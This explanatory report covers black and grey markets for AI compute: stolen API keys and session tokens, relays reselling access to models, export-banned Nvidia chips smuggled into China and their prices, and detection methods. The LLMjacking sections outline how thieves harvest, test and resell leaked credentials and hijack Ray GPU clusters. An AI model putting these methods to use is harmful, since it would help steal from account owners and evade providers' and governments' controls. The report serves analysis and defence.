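# Black markets for AI compute: stolen access, corrupt allocation, covert compute farms and their detection

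## What compute is, who rations it, and when a trade in it is illicit

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes from chips housed in buildings and powered by electricity, but most users pay for the chips' work without ever seeing them. A black market in compute is illegal trade in that capacity. It exists because compute is expensive and because providers and governments refuse it to many people who could pay. So people steal access and resell it, smuggle chips across borders, and use intermediaries to rent chips they are not allowed to own. Some may also bribe the officials who allocate compute, or run chips at sites hidden from the authorities, but the evidence for this is much thinner.

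### Three ways to have compute, and how to count it

A firm can own AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 (also called GPUs or accelerators). It can rent machines that contain these chips, usually by the hour, and run what it likes on them. Or it can buy only the answers from a model that someone else runs. In that case, the customer's software sends requests through the provider's API, the channel that programs use to reach a model, and the provider bills the account that matches the API key, a secret code sent with each request. A monthly chatbot subscription is a simpler way to buy a model's answers. These differences matter to thieves and smugglers because someone has to carry a chip across a border, while a customer can use a rented machine from another continent and an API key fits in a chat message.

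Providers meter answers in tokens, small pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak calculation rate. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, measures that rate in 8-bit operations per second. On this scale, 400 of Nvidia's older A100s equal 126 H100s, while some 80,000 chips in one American prosecution, about half of them newer B200s, equal roughly 141,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the capacity of Colossus 2, the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites of mid-2024.

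Electricity is another measure of compute, useful when the number of chips in a building is undisclosed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the rated power of one chip by the number of chips, then by 1.82 for the rest of the hardware, then by the ratio of the site's total power to the power its computers use, which averaged 1.14 at specialised AI sites in 2023. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone and about 14.5 MW for the whole site at peak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure, about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a rounded 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

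The round figure is good enough for most purposes, but it will become outdated. If chips do 1.26 times as much work per watt each year, as Epoch AI assumes for its projections, 10 MW will power twice as many H100-equivalents after three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a rate of 1.6, at which the doubling takes about eighteen months. A 10 MW site is large but not rare. The same paper cites an estimate of about 500 larger data centres worldwide.

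### Who rations it

Price mostly determines who gets compute, but providers also set conditions of their own. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, limits use to supported regions in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and these exclude China. In September 2025 it announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that it would also bar organisations more than half owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it may block accounts that use its services from an unsupported country or offer access there.

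Governments ration the hardware through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods to certain places or users without a licence. The United States has controlled the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

Public bodies such as universities and research funders also award machine time, or money to pay for it, to applicants who qualify. The Supreme Court of Virginia described an early scheme of this kind in *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977). Virginia Polytechnic Institute leased a computer from IBM and gave each department a dollar allotment of computer time. The allotments were bookkeeping credits, and no money changed hands. An authorised administrator filled out a form to assign part of the allotment to a person, and the computer center then issued an account number and the key to a numbered, locked post office box.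 The account number and box number together served as the access code, much as an API key does today, and the center would not run a job without them.

Finally, a provider needs permission from the authorities before it can operate. A company building a large data centre needs land, building permits and a grid connection. Some states also license the service. China treats AI services as illegal unless their operators have filed with the authorities and undergone a security assessment, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has studied the Chinese trade in access to American models.

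### What makes a trade illicit

Each of these ways of rationing compute has a rule that people can break. Those who won't pay the price can steal compute, which violates property rights. Those excluded by a provider can gain access under another name, which breaches its contract. Smugglers can evade export controls, officials can hand out public allotments as favours, and developers can build without a permit or buy one illicitly.

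An illicit compute market is one in which people or organisations exchange chips, machine time, account access or the right to an allocation for some benefit, in a way that breaks a rule of property, contract, export law, public duty or licensing, or at least defeats the rule's purpose. It is a black market if the trade breaks the law, and a grey market if the trade only breaches a contract or gets round a rule's purpose without clearly breaking the rule.

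These labels apply to transactions, so the same goods can move from one label to another as they are resold. A broker who ships a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks American law, but the dealer who then sells it inside China breaks no Chinese law, as Epoch AI points out. Similarly, a reseller who splits up a subscription he has paid for is in breach of contract, but if he opened the account with a stolen card, he has also committed a crime.

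| Form | What changes hands | Rule broken | Black or grey | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen access, including LLMjacking (running language models on someone else's account, key or server at the owner's expense) | Account access, machine time | Property and computer-crime law | Black | Documented |
| Resale through relays and false accounts | Account access | Provider's contract; in China also the filing rule | Grey, and black where theft or fraud supplies the accounts | Documented |
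| Diversion of banned chips | Chips | Export law | Black at the border; resale is legal within China | Documented, size uncertain |
| Renting restricted chips abroad | Machine time | Export law, more strictly since November 2026 | Grey where lawful, black where a supplier lacks a required licence | Documented as an open business; little record yet under the new rule |
| Corrupt allocation | Right to an allocation, permit or licence | Public duty | Black | Mainly close analogues |
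| Covert compute farm | Chips for a hidden site, or machine time on it | Licensing and declaration duties, mostly proposed | Depends on the rules that states adopt | Mostly anticipated |

The evidence is very uneven. Relays are services that forward customers' requests to a provider through accounts the relay controls, without the provider's consent. They advertise openly, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 17 of them through the code behind 187 academic papers. The evidence on chip diversion includes indictments and a good deal of investigative reporting. Epoch AI added up allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, most still unproven in court, and estimated that the total was likely more than twice that.

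The evidence for corrupt allocation is weaker. Officials have long taken bribes for permits, quotas and public contracts, and they could take them for awarding compute too, but the argument that this happens with AI compute rests mainly on those parallels. Covert compute farms, sites full of AI chips that their operators deliberately hide from the authorities entitled to know about them, are mostly a worry about the future. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss hidden sites as something that a proposed international agreement on AI would have to find, and do not describe an existing trade. Such farms also fit the definition a little awkwardly, because an owner who runs hidden chips only for his own use trades nothing once he has them. He does, however, need a market that supplies chips outside the channels governments watch.

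### Whether anyone can steal computer time

In 1977 Virginia's highest court held that running up a bill on somebody else's computer was not theft.

Charles Lund was a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, and his dissertation required the university's computer. His adviser neglected to arrange a computer allotment for him, and Lund used other people's. Departments complained of charges they had not authorised, and in October 1974 the university put him under surveillance. When confronted, he first denied everything, then gave the investigator seven keys to other people's boxes. The director of the computer center said the unauthorised spending on those seven accounts was $5,065. From the punched cards and print-outs in Lund's apartment, he estimated that the total might be $26,384.16. The trial court found Lund guilty of grand larceny and gave him a suspended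 sentence of two years.

The Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the judgment. Common-law larceny requires taking and carrying away another person's goods with intent to deprive the owner of them permanently. The court reasoned that nobody can carry away time or services, and that it had to read criminal statutes strictly. The Virginia statutes referred to goods, chattels and property but did not contain the word "use". The court cited a 1927 New York decision that a defendant who ran wool through another person's spinning machinery without permission had not committed larceny.

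The prosecution also argued that Lund had taken the print-outs, which had required thousands of dollars' worth of computing to produce. But the court refused to value them at what they cost to make, and the director had already testified that they were worth only as much as scrap paper. Four faculty members had told the trial court that Lund would have received the computer time, or probably would have, if he had asked properly. Their testimony makes him a sympathetic defendant, but the ruling did not depend on it, and the same reasoning would have protected a stranger who used the machine for profit.

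In 1978 Virginia's legislature passed a statute that made computer time and services property, and in 1984 it replaced this with a full computer-crimes law, according to the lawyers' handbook *Virginia Business Torts* (2019). The *Virginia Computer Crimes Act* (1984), in its current form, defines computer services to include computer time and counts them as property that can be the subject of larceny and embezzlement, the point on which Lund had won. It also makes it a separate offence, theft of computer services, to wilfully obtain them without authority. The offence is a misdemeanour, or a felony if the services are worth $2,500 or more. A person acts without authority if he knows, or reasonably should know, that he has no permission, or if he knowingly exceeds the permission he has. Lund's $5,065 would be above the felony threshold, and the sock would probably be evidence that he knew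 he had no permission.

Federal law gives less weight to mere use of a computer. One clause of the computer-fraud statute, as published on govinfo, the US government's document site, punishes anyone who gains unauthorised access with intent to defraud and thereby obtains anything of value. The clause does not apply if the person obtains only the use of the computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year.

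Both laws thus depend on a sum of money, and the method of calculating it can matter a great deal. *Eckle Gladey Penley, Jr. v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2008) shows this, although it concerned household electricity and a separate statute on utilities. Penley had taken electricity worth $82.29 through an illegal meter. The trial court added the power company's fees for investigating and disconnecting him, which raised the total above the $200 threshold for a felony. The Court of Appeals of Virginia removed the fees because the value of a stolen service is the value of what the thief took, at the time he took it. If courts treat compute the same way, a victim's clean-up costs would not count towards the offence. The value of the stolen compute itself may still be disputed. A heavy user on a flat monthly subscription can use compute that would cost far more than the subscription at the provider's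 price per token, and the statute does not settle which price applies.

### Four hard cases

A worker who pays for a chatbot and lends a colleague the password breaches the contract. Anthropic forbids subscribers to share their login details or make the account available to anyone else, and OpenAI has the same rule for individuals in its *Europe Terms of Use*. But there is no market here, because the worker gets nothing in return. Read literally, Virginia's definition of acting without authority might cover the colleague, who has no agreement with the provider, though it would be odd to apply a law on theft when somebody has paid the bill. OpenAI's *Business terms* separately forbid customers to resell or lease access to an account. Qian describes operators who split a $200 monthly plan among several paying users, each with an hourly quota of tokens. Such reselling is a grey market, and it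 differs from lending a password only in the payment and the scale.

A student who mines cryptocurrency on a university cluster raises the opposite difficulty, because the theft is clear but the trade is less clear. The student has permission to use the machines for coursework or research and knowingly goes beyond it, which is one of the two ways of acting without authority under the Code of Virginia. The student also lacks Lund's excuse, since no committee would have awarded the time for mining. The student never sells the cluster's time directly, but a mining network pays coins to whoever performs its calculations, without checking who owns the machine. The student is therefore in effect selling stolen machine time, which makes this a black-market trade.

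A researcher who uses a relay from a country the provider does not serve is harder to judge. A customer in China cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, but can pay a relay a modest sum in local currency for access. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat such use, taken alone, as misconduct by the individual, given the cost of official access and the pressure on academics to publish. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the 187 papers in their survey. The transaction still gets around the provider's regional ban, so it is at least grey. The relay's operator risks more because he is also running an AI service in China without the required filing, though Qian reports that small operators usually go unpunished. If the relay draws on accounts bought with stolen cards, the researcher is also buying stolen goods, though he cannot see where the access came from.

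A strict definition of a relay is useful because many lawful companies also act as intermediaries between customers and models. Zhang and colleagues count a service as a relay only if it sells access on its own credentials or credits and does not publicly document where it sends the requests. This excludes cloud companies with an open distribution agreement and software that only forwards requests under the user's own key.

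The last case is a Chinese firm that may not import an advanced chip and so rents time on one in another country. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described this as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. The firm used the chip remotely, and the chip stayed where it was lawfully held. Such a rental meets the definition above only under its final clause, on defeating a rule's purpose, and calling it illicit stretches the word. The American government evidently considered the purpose decisive. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), presented a new rule as a way to stop firms from circumventing chip restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

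The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute, above a set threshold, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain a licence. A rental contract that was legally ambiguous in October can therefore put a supplier in breach of the rule by late February, even if the chips, the customer and the work stay the same. Older contracts may also be at risk, because the rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster call contestable.

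## Why stolen access sells at a discount and banned chips at a premium

Stolen access to a language model usually costs less than the provider charges, while a banned chip costs more than lawful buyers pay elsewhere. In January 2026 one criminal marketplace was selling access at around half price. In November dealers in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the American price for a server full of Nvidia chips. The same comparison of costs and alternatives explains both patterns.

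### The lowest and highest possible price

A seller needs a price that covers what the goods cost him plus his expected loss, which is the chance of trouble multiplied by the damage it would do. Trouble might mean a cancelled account, a seizure at the border or a prison sentence. The most a buyer will pay is the value of the goods to him, minus what he gives up by passing over his best lawful option. So a sale can happen only if

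C + L ≤ P ≤ V − A

where P is the price, C the seller's cost, L the seller's expected loss, V the value of the illicit goods to the buyer, and A the net benefit of the next-best lawful option (its value to the buyer minus its price). If the buyer has no lawful option worth taking, A is zero and the price can rise as far as V. A better or cheaper lawful option raises A and brings the ceiling down.

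Stolen access has to be cheap, as an invented example shows. Suppose a month of official access costs $100 and is worth $150 to a customer, so A is $50. Stolen access to the same model may stop working at any hour, so the customer values it at only $105. The ceiling is then $105 minus $50, or $55, which is a 45% discount on a product worth 30% less to the customer. The thief can accept that price because someone else pays the bill, so C is close to zero. He also has reason to sell quickly, before the owner notices.

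A smuggler has to buy the goods. The Wire China, a business magazine, reports that a Texas businessman ordered 2,400 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each. He falsely named a company in Thailand as the user and later pleaded guilty to smuggling. A smuggler also has to pay for freight and middlemen, and risks losing everything. Federal agents detained the first consignment of that order in Atlanta. When they later removed other chips from a New Jersey warehouse, members of the ring thought thieves had taken them and, according to court documents, paid a $1 million ransom to get them back.

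The inequality gives only a range for the price, and competition determines where in that range it settles. If many sellers can get the goods, they undercut each other until the price is near the bottom. If the goods are scarce, buyers bid against each other and push the price towards the top.

### Access at a fraction of list price

The usual figure for stolen access, 40 to 60% below list price, comes from *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report by the security company Pillar Security. The figure covers one marketplace, silver.inc, which resold access to more than 30 model providers. The report's overview gives the range without the prices behind it, and Pillar sells protection against this kind of theft. The figure is plausible but weak evidence for the market as a whole.

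Relays can be far cheaper. *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (Matt Lenhard, Vectoral, July 2026) describes a package on one operator's price-comparison site that offered the equivalent of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. The article gives the price as roughly $0.13 per dollar of credit, but 425 divided by 3,333 is 0.13 yuan, which is about two US cents, or 2% of list price. Most customers may pay much more than this one advertised price.

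No honest reseller could charge so little. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026), a short commentary on Lenhard's findings, explains that relays can do so because they draw on free trials, unprotected support chatbots and stolen cards. They probably pass the saving on because they compete with each other. The ten busiest relays that Vectoral tracks get 3.6 million visits a month in total, and customers can compare their prices on dedicated sites. Without that competition, many customers might well pay more than list price, because they are in China and cannot buy from the American providers at all, which makes A small for them.

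The customer may also be getting less than advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints at three relays, and 11 failed a check meant to identify the model answering. On a set of medical examination questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the relays. A relay that substitutes a cheaper model without saying so cuts V for the customer and C for itself, so part of the apparent discount may be the normal price of a worse product. Zhang and colleagues also report that four of the 17 relays in their survey had closed by the time they wrote.

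### What banned chips have cost

Epoch AI's tables of smuggling cases list both a manufacturer's price and a resale price for two brokers' deals. In one, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, a markup of about 100%. In the other, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of about 28%. Epoch AI marks the $50 million as approximate. The $103 million seems to come from a 2024 New York Times investigation. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* says a trader showed the reporters evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips at that price. Part of each markup has to cover the costs and risks of getting the chips to China.

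Official records provide a check on traders' claims. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 a chip. But the chips came bundled in much larger contracts, and this average is hard to compare with the list price of any one model.

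The best price series is for servers with eight of Nvidia's newest chips. It starts with the B200 in Wu and Olcott (2025), *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation based partly on sales contracts. Four people in the industry gave Reuters the prices for its successor, the B300, which appear in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* summarises what chip traders told the Financial Times by June 2026. The October price is from *倒卖B300*, an investigation of the resale trade by the Chinese magazine Caijing (财经杂志), and the November price is from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

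| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | Chinese price as a multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to $489,000) | Not stated | About 1.5 | Wu and Olcott |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About 4 million yuan ($570,000) | About $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
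| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Nearly $400,000 | 2.8 | Tom's Hardware |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | About $550,000 | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | Not stated | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

The multiples are approximate. Reuters and the Financial Times differ by about $150,000 on the server's American price, and using Reuters' figure would make the June multiple 2.0. Tax may also inflate the Chinese prices. Goods imported to the mainland from Hong Kong carry 13% value-added tax, and a contract that 财经杂志 saw included tax in the price. If the late-2025 quotes did too, there was almost no premium by Reuters' figures.

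Most of the prices from 2026 are also asking prices, in a market where it can be hard to find anything to buy. One would-be broker told 财经杂志 that he had waited outside a Shenzhen hotel where a seller of B300s was supposed to be staying, and found forty or fifty brokers there. After two months he had not completed a sale. In early December, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the B300 stood at $3 million and that Shenzhen resellers said none were left in stock.

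Rents are another reason to treat the October price with caution. At the American rate of late October 2026, $7.72 per chip per hour, a fully used B300 server would bring in about $45,000 a month. Before electricity costs, an American owner could recover a $550,000 purchase price in about a year, but someone who paid $2.5 million in Shenzhen would need more than four and a half years. Unless Chinese rents were far above American ones by then, the October price makes sense only for buyers who badly need the machine for their own work or expect to resell it for even more.

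Chips sold for later delivery are cheaper. On 8 September a B300 for delivery in four to eight weeks cost 10.3 million yuan, when dealers were asking more than 15 million for one on the spot. The gap is partly due to the wait, but the buyer also risks the seller breaking the contract. In the magazine's example, a seller agrees to a price of 7 million yuan, and the spot price passes 13 million before delivery. He can pay a 30% penalty of 2.1 million, sell to someone else and still come out almost 4 million ahead. Undelivered servers and stolen API keys both sell at a discount largely because the buyer may end up with nothing.

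Little of the margin reaches the small brokers. The man at the hotel hoped for a fee of $5,000 a server, about 0.2% of the October price. 财经杂志 found that the large profits go to transit companies outside mainland China, which can get the servers.

### What a change in price shows about enforcement

The premium on banned chips can fall because enforcement weakens, demand weakens or a lawful substitute appears. Weaker enforcement makes smuggling cheaper, so the price falls and more banned chips are sold. In the other two cases, the price falls but fewer banned chips are sold. Judging enforcement from the premium therefore also requires knowing the quantity sold. Lawful sales help to separate the other two causes, since they should rise if buyers have switched to a new substitute and fall if buyers want less compute.

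Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier American export controls. China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the Commerce Department required a licence for it and the sales stopped. Chinese buyers had lost their best lawful option, which raised the most they would pay for other chips. Wu and Olcott estimate that distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in the next three months. Yet the price of a B200 server fell from over 4 million yuan in mid-May to between 3 and 3.5 million by late July.

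Some of that fall probably came from growing supply. The largest known seller alone had received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each. But in mid-July Nvidia announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 again, and several distributors reported a noticeable drop in black-market sales, which suggests that demand had weakened. One distributor said buyers were weighing their options now that the H20 was back. The Financial Times published its prices about a week after the announcement and did not report when in those two months they fell, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from each cause. Someone who saw only the prices could easily have attributed the whole fall to lax enforcement.

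The buyers had also reacted to a supply that mostly did not arrive. China later restricted imports of the H20, and Epoch AI could not tell whether black-market sales then recovered.

In December 2025 Washington went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200. The Wire China thought this might reduce smuggling, and the inequality implies that it would if the chips arrived, but the chips did not arrive. By April 2026 both governments had approved the sales but still disagreed about the conditions, according to The Standard. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Chinese customs had orders to block the chips and that the American commerce secretary had confirmed that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies. The price of a B300 server doubled in the meantime, so delivery mattered much more to the premium than permission to sell.

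Tougher enforcement was part of the reason for the rise. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. Reuters' sources said the crackdown had dried up supply. They also pointed to strong demand, and Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of worldwide token use had gone from 5% to 32% in a year. The price of servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, tripled from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. Dealers were selling stock that was already in China, so the new danger at the border had not raised their costs. Buyers would now pay more for any chip available, because newer ones had become scarce and buyers had more work to run.

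The November rule on remote access to chips abroad affected buyers' alternatives more directly. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that, a week before the announcement, the price of a B300 server had already reached $2.8 million. The rule therefore cannot explain most of the year's rise. By then, Nvidia itself was requiring partners to keep to a 51% quota of non-Chinese business.

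Rents show the effect of the rule more clearly, because they rose in China while they fell in America. Banned Nvidia chips had been cheaper to use in China than in America in 2024, as GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* noted, but Chinese rents had caught up by June 2026. They rose by almost another 10% from mid-November, 方 writes. Meanwhile the B300 rent in an American index fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, though it was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the head of the company behind the index, who said that Asian data centres were trying to sell Americans the capacity they had meant for Chinese customers. Some owners also tried to sell the hardware itself, offering thousands of B300s after the announcement, as Stan (2026) reports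 in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. A rule that stopped Chinese customers from renting chips abroad could push rents up in China and down in America in the same weeks, even if it stopped no smuggling, whereas a change in worldwide demand could not.

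## Stolen access: hijacked accounts, keys and machines

Access to compute is stolen if someone uses the compute without the owner's consent and the owner either pays for that capacity or loses the use of it. How much the owner loses depends on what the thief took.

### Login sessions, API keys, cloud accounts and servers

When a user logs in to a chatbot, the site stores a session token in the browser so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) explains that anyone who copies the token can get in without the password or the second login step. On a flat monthly plan, the thief uses up the owner's quota but adds nothing to the bill.

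Losing an API key is worse, because the provider charges the owner for every token used until the key expires or someone revokes it. Without a spending limit, the bill can keep growing.

A hijacked cloud account can give an intruder more than a stolen key or machine. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines and sell access to language models through the same account, so an intruder with enough rights can start GPU machines, create new keys and switch on AI services. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several recent incidents in which the victims had never activated those AI services themselves.

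Finally, thieves can take over a server that runs AI software, often because the owner left it open to the internet without a password. The owner loses machine time and electricity, and may never notice because no provider bills them for the stolen work.

### From exposure to the bill

Thieves often don't need to break in to get a key, because owners publish keys by accident. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 64,024 different key pairs for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in public code, datasets and software packages. The company retested the 10,616 complete pairs, and 88% still worked. Of these, 768 gave full administrative rights over a corporate account. The median age of the working keys was about five years. These are general cloud keys, and many of the accounts may have no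 use for AI, so the figures are better evidence of how long leaked keys keep working than of how much AI access has leaked.

Session tokens usually leak through infostealers, malicious programs that copy tokens and keys from an infected computer. Kirk's team at the identity company Okta analysed a collection of such data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. The team found thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI providers, and dozens of valid API keys in plain text. But the count includes logins for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which each use one login for many services, so many of the tokens may belong to people who have never paid for AI. The collection is also a single release by criminals, and there is no reason to think it is representative.

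Thieves find exposed keys automatically and quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers set up with fake AWS credentials. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from one decoy. Within ten seconds, someone was trying them on the cheapest model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. The same operator took 53 sets in six days.

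Thieves test stolen keys before selling them, because a key may be dead or restricted. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), the first description of this crime, published by the security company Sysdig, describes a script that checked stolen credentials against ten AI services. The script determined which models each key could reach, what the quotas were, and whether the owner was recording prompts, all without putting real questions to the models. Two years later, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one group was sending test requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.

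By the end of 2024, the people who sold access were often not the people who built the tools. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a network the company calls Storm-2139, made up of creators who wrote software, providers who adapted it and sold it in several price tiers, and users. Its members had collected Microsoft customers' credentials from public sources. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These details come from Microsoft, the plaintiff. Someone wrote to Microsoft's lawyers that one of the group's services had over 3,500 users, but this is weak evidence because suspected members were blaming each other at the time.

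Pillar Security presented Operation Bizarre Bazaar in January 2026 as the first attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace, though Storm-2139 had already sold stolen access to paying customers and Microsoft had already named people behind it. The way the operation found servers to exploit was more novel. Cohen and Fogel describe bots that searched the internet for unprotected model servers, a second set of machines that tested those servers, and a storefront, silver.inc, that sold access to them. The tests came two to eight hours after the scans, on average. Pillar ties the testing machines to silver.inc but acknowledges that the storefront may have used other people's public scan results, so the bots may not have belonged to the same business.

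The most recent cases come from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some groups now specialise in breaking into companies, while others pool the stolen access and resell it through relays. One such service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable lawful subscription cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers concluded that only stolen keys could make that price profitable, and they traced keys stolen from one victim to the service.

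Less is documented about what customers do with the access. Most of the requests Sysdig recorded in the first half of 2024 were for role-play, according to the news site CyberInsider, and some came from users in countries the providers did not serve, such as Russia. Storm-2139's customers made sexual images of celebrities. Both findings predate today's AI agents, which can use far more tokens on a single task, so they may be a poor guide to current demand.

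Victims often learn of the theft from the bill. Kirk writes that a software architect found $25,000 of unauthorised charges on his in April 2026. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's finding that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day for some victims and reached $1 million in total for others before anyone cut off the access. In the Jet Night case, the thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the victim's token costs came to nearly $1 million. If those calls produced the whole bill, they cost about $2 each, but the eight hours may have been only the busiest part of a longer theft. Kirk had described a bill of nearly $1 million two months earlier, possibly the same one, so adding the two figures could count one loss twice.

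### Hijacked GPU clusters

Thieves also take whole clusters of machines. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a campaign that their company, Oligo Security, identified in early November 2025. The attackers took control of clusters running Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. They used a well-known weakness in Ray, though whether it counts as a flaw is disputed.

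According to the cloud security company Wiz, the intruders submitted their programs as if they were ordinary Ray jobs. The programs counted the processors and GPUs and searched for passwords to cloud accounts and databases. They then copied themselves to every working machine in the cluster without another break-in, using the scheduler that Ray provides for distributing work.

The attackers used the clusters mainly to mine cryptocurrency, and also to flood other websites with traffic. Although they had stolen AI hardware, these accounts contain no evidence that they sold it to anyone who wanted to train or run a model. Mining is an easy way to profit from stolen machine time, as it would be for the student on the university cluster, while a customer who wants to train a model needs machines that stay available for days or weeks, which a thief can't promise. This may be why hijacked clusters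 have so far been used more for mining than for AI.

The size of the campaign is unclear. Cyberwarzone's *ShadowRay 2.0* reports that more than 230,500 Ray servers are exposed to the internet, but the number hijacked could be a small part of that.

### What decoy servers can show

Much of the public evidence on this trade comes from decoys (honeypots), which are servers or keys planted to look valuable and record whoever accesses them. Legitimate customers have no reason to use them, so they produce few false alarms. Decoys can show that thieves are active, what they look for and how fast they work. hrbrmstr's measurement of ten seconds is a good example.

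Attacks on decoys are a poor measure of the size of the trade. Pillar's 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day for about 36 days, were attempts on its own decoy machines. They don't show how many victims there were, and one automated script can produce thousands of sessions. All 53 of the credentials that hrbrmstr lost went to a single operator. Not all of Pillar's traffic concerned stolen compute, either. By late January, 60% of it came from a separate actor looking for servers that connect models to a company's files and databases, probably as a way further into the company.

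Decoys on the open internet also miss anything thieves take by other routes, such as sessions copied from an infected laptop. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon's decoys recorded in detail the methods of attackers who used AI agents to hunt for keys, but that there was little information about actual victims.

Truesec's *LLMjacking Is a New Cyber Threat* mentions an operation with almost 33,000 internet addresses running software that distributes and resells API quota. A count of addresses does not show how much quota is sold through each machine or what share of it is stolen. Providers' records of disputed charges would be the best measure of stolen access, and providers could publish them in aggregate without naming any customer.

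### How owners and providers can detect the theft

The earliest way to stop a theft is to find the leaked key before a thief does. Code-hosting sites, cloud providers and the owners themselves can all search public code for text that looks like a key. AWS attaches a quarantine policy to a user whose key it knows to be public. But scanning has to cover more than code. Truffle Security's largest source was Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where it found 8,482 working keys in 3,394 public datasets. And 43% of the exposed secrets appeared in more than one place, so deleting one copy often leaves others public. Scanning public pages can't find a token that malware took from a browser, and it will often be too slow to stop a thief who needs ten seconds. It causes honest users little trouble unless the provider disables the key automatically, which breaks whatever depended on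 it.

Customers usually have to set the threshold for a spending alert themselves, and most don't. Only 9.5% of the keys in Truffle Security's study had a budget alert. Spending alerts miss small test requests and any theft that stays within a busy account's normal range. An alert with a low threshold also goes off whenever the company launches something popular, and people learn to ignore it.

A location alert catches a key that is normally used in one office and is suddenly used on another continent. But thieves can evade it by routing their traffic through other people's connections, and honest employees can trigger it when they travel. Kirk recommends a stricter version for API keys, in which the provider refuses any request that doesn't come from an approved IP address. This is a strong defence for a program that always runs on the same server, but it would be a nuisance for staff who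 work from home, and it fails if the thief is already inside the company's network.

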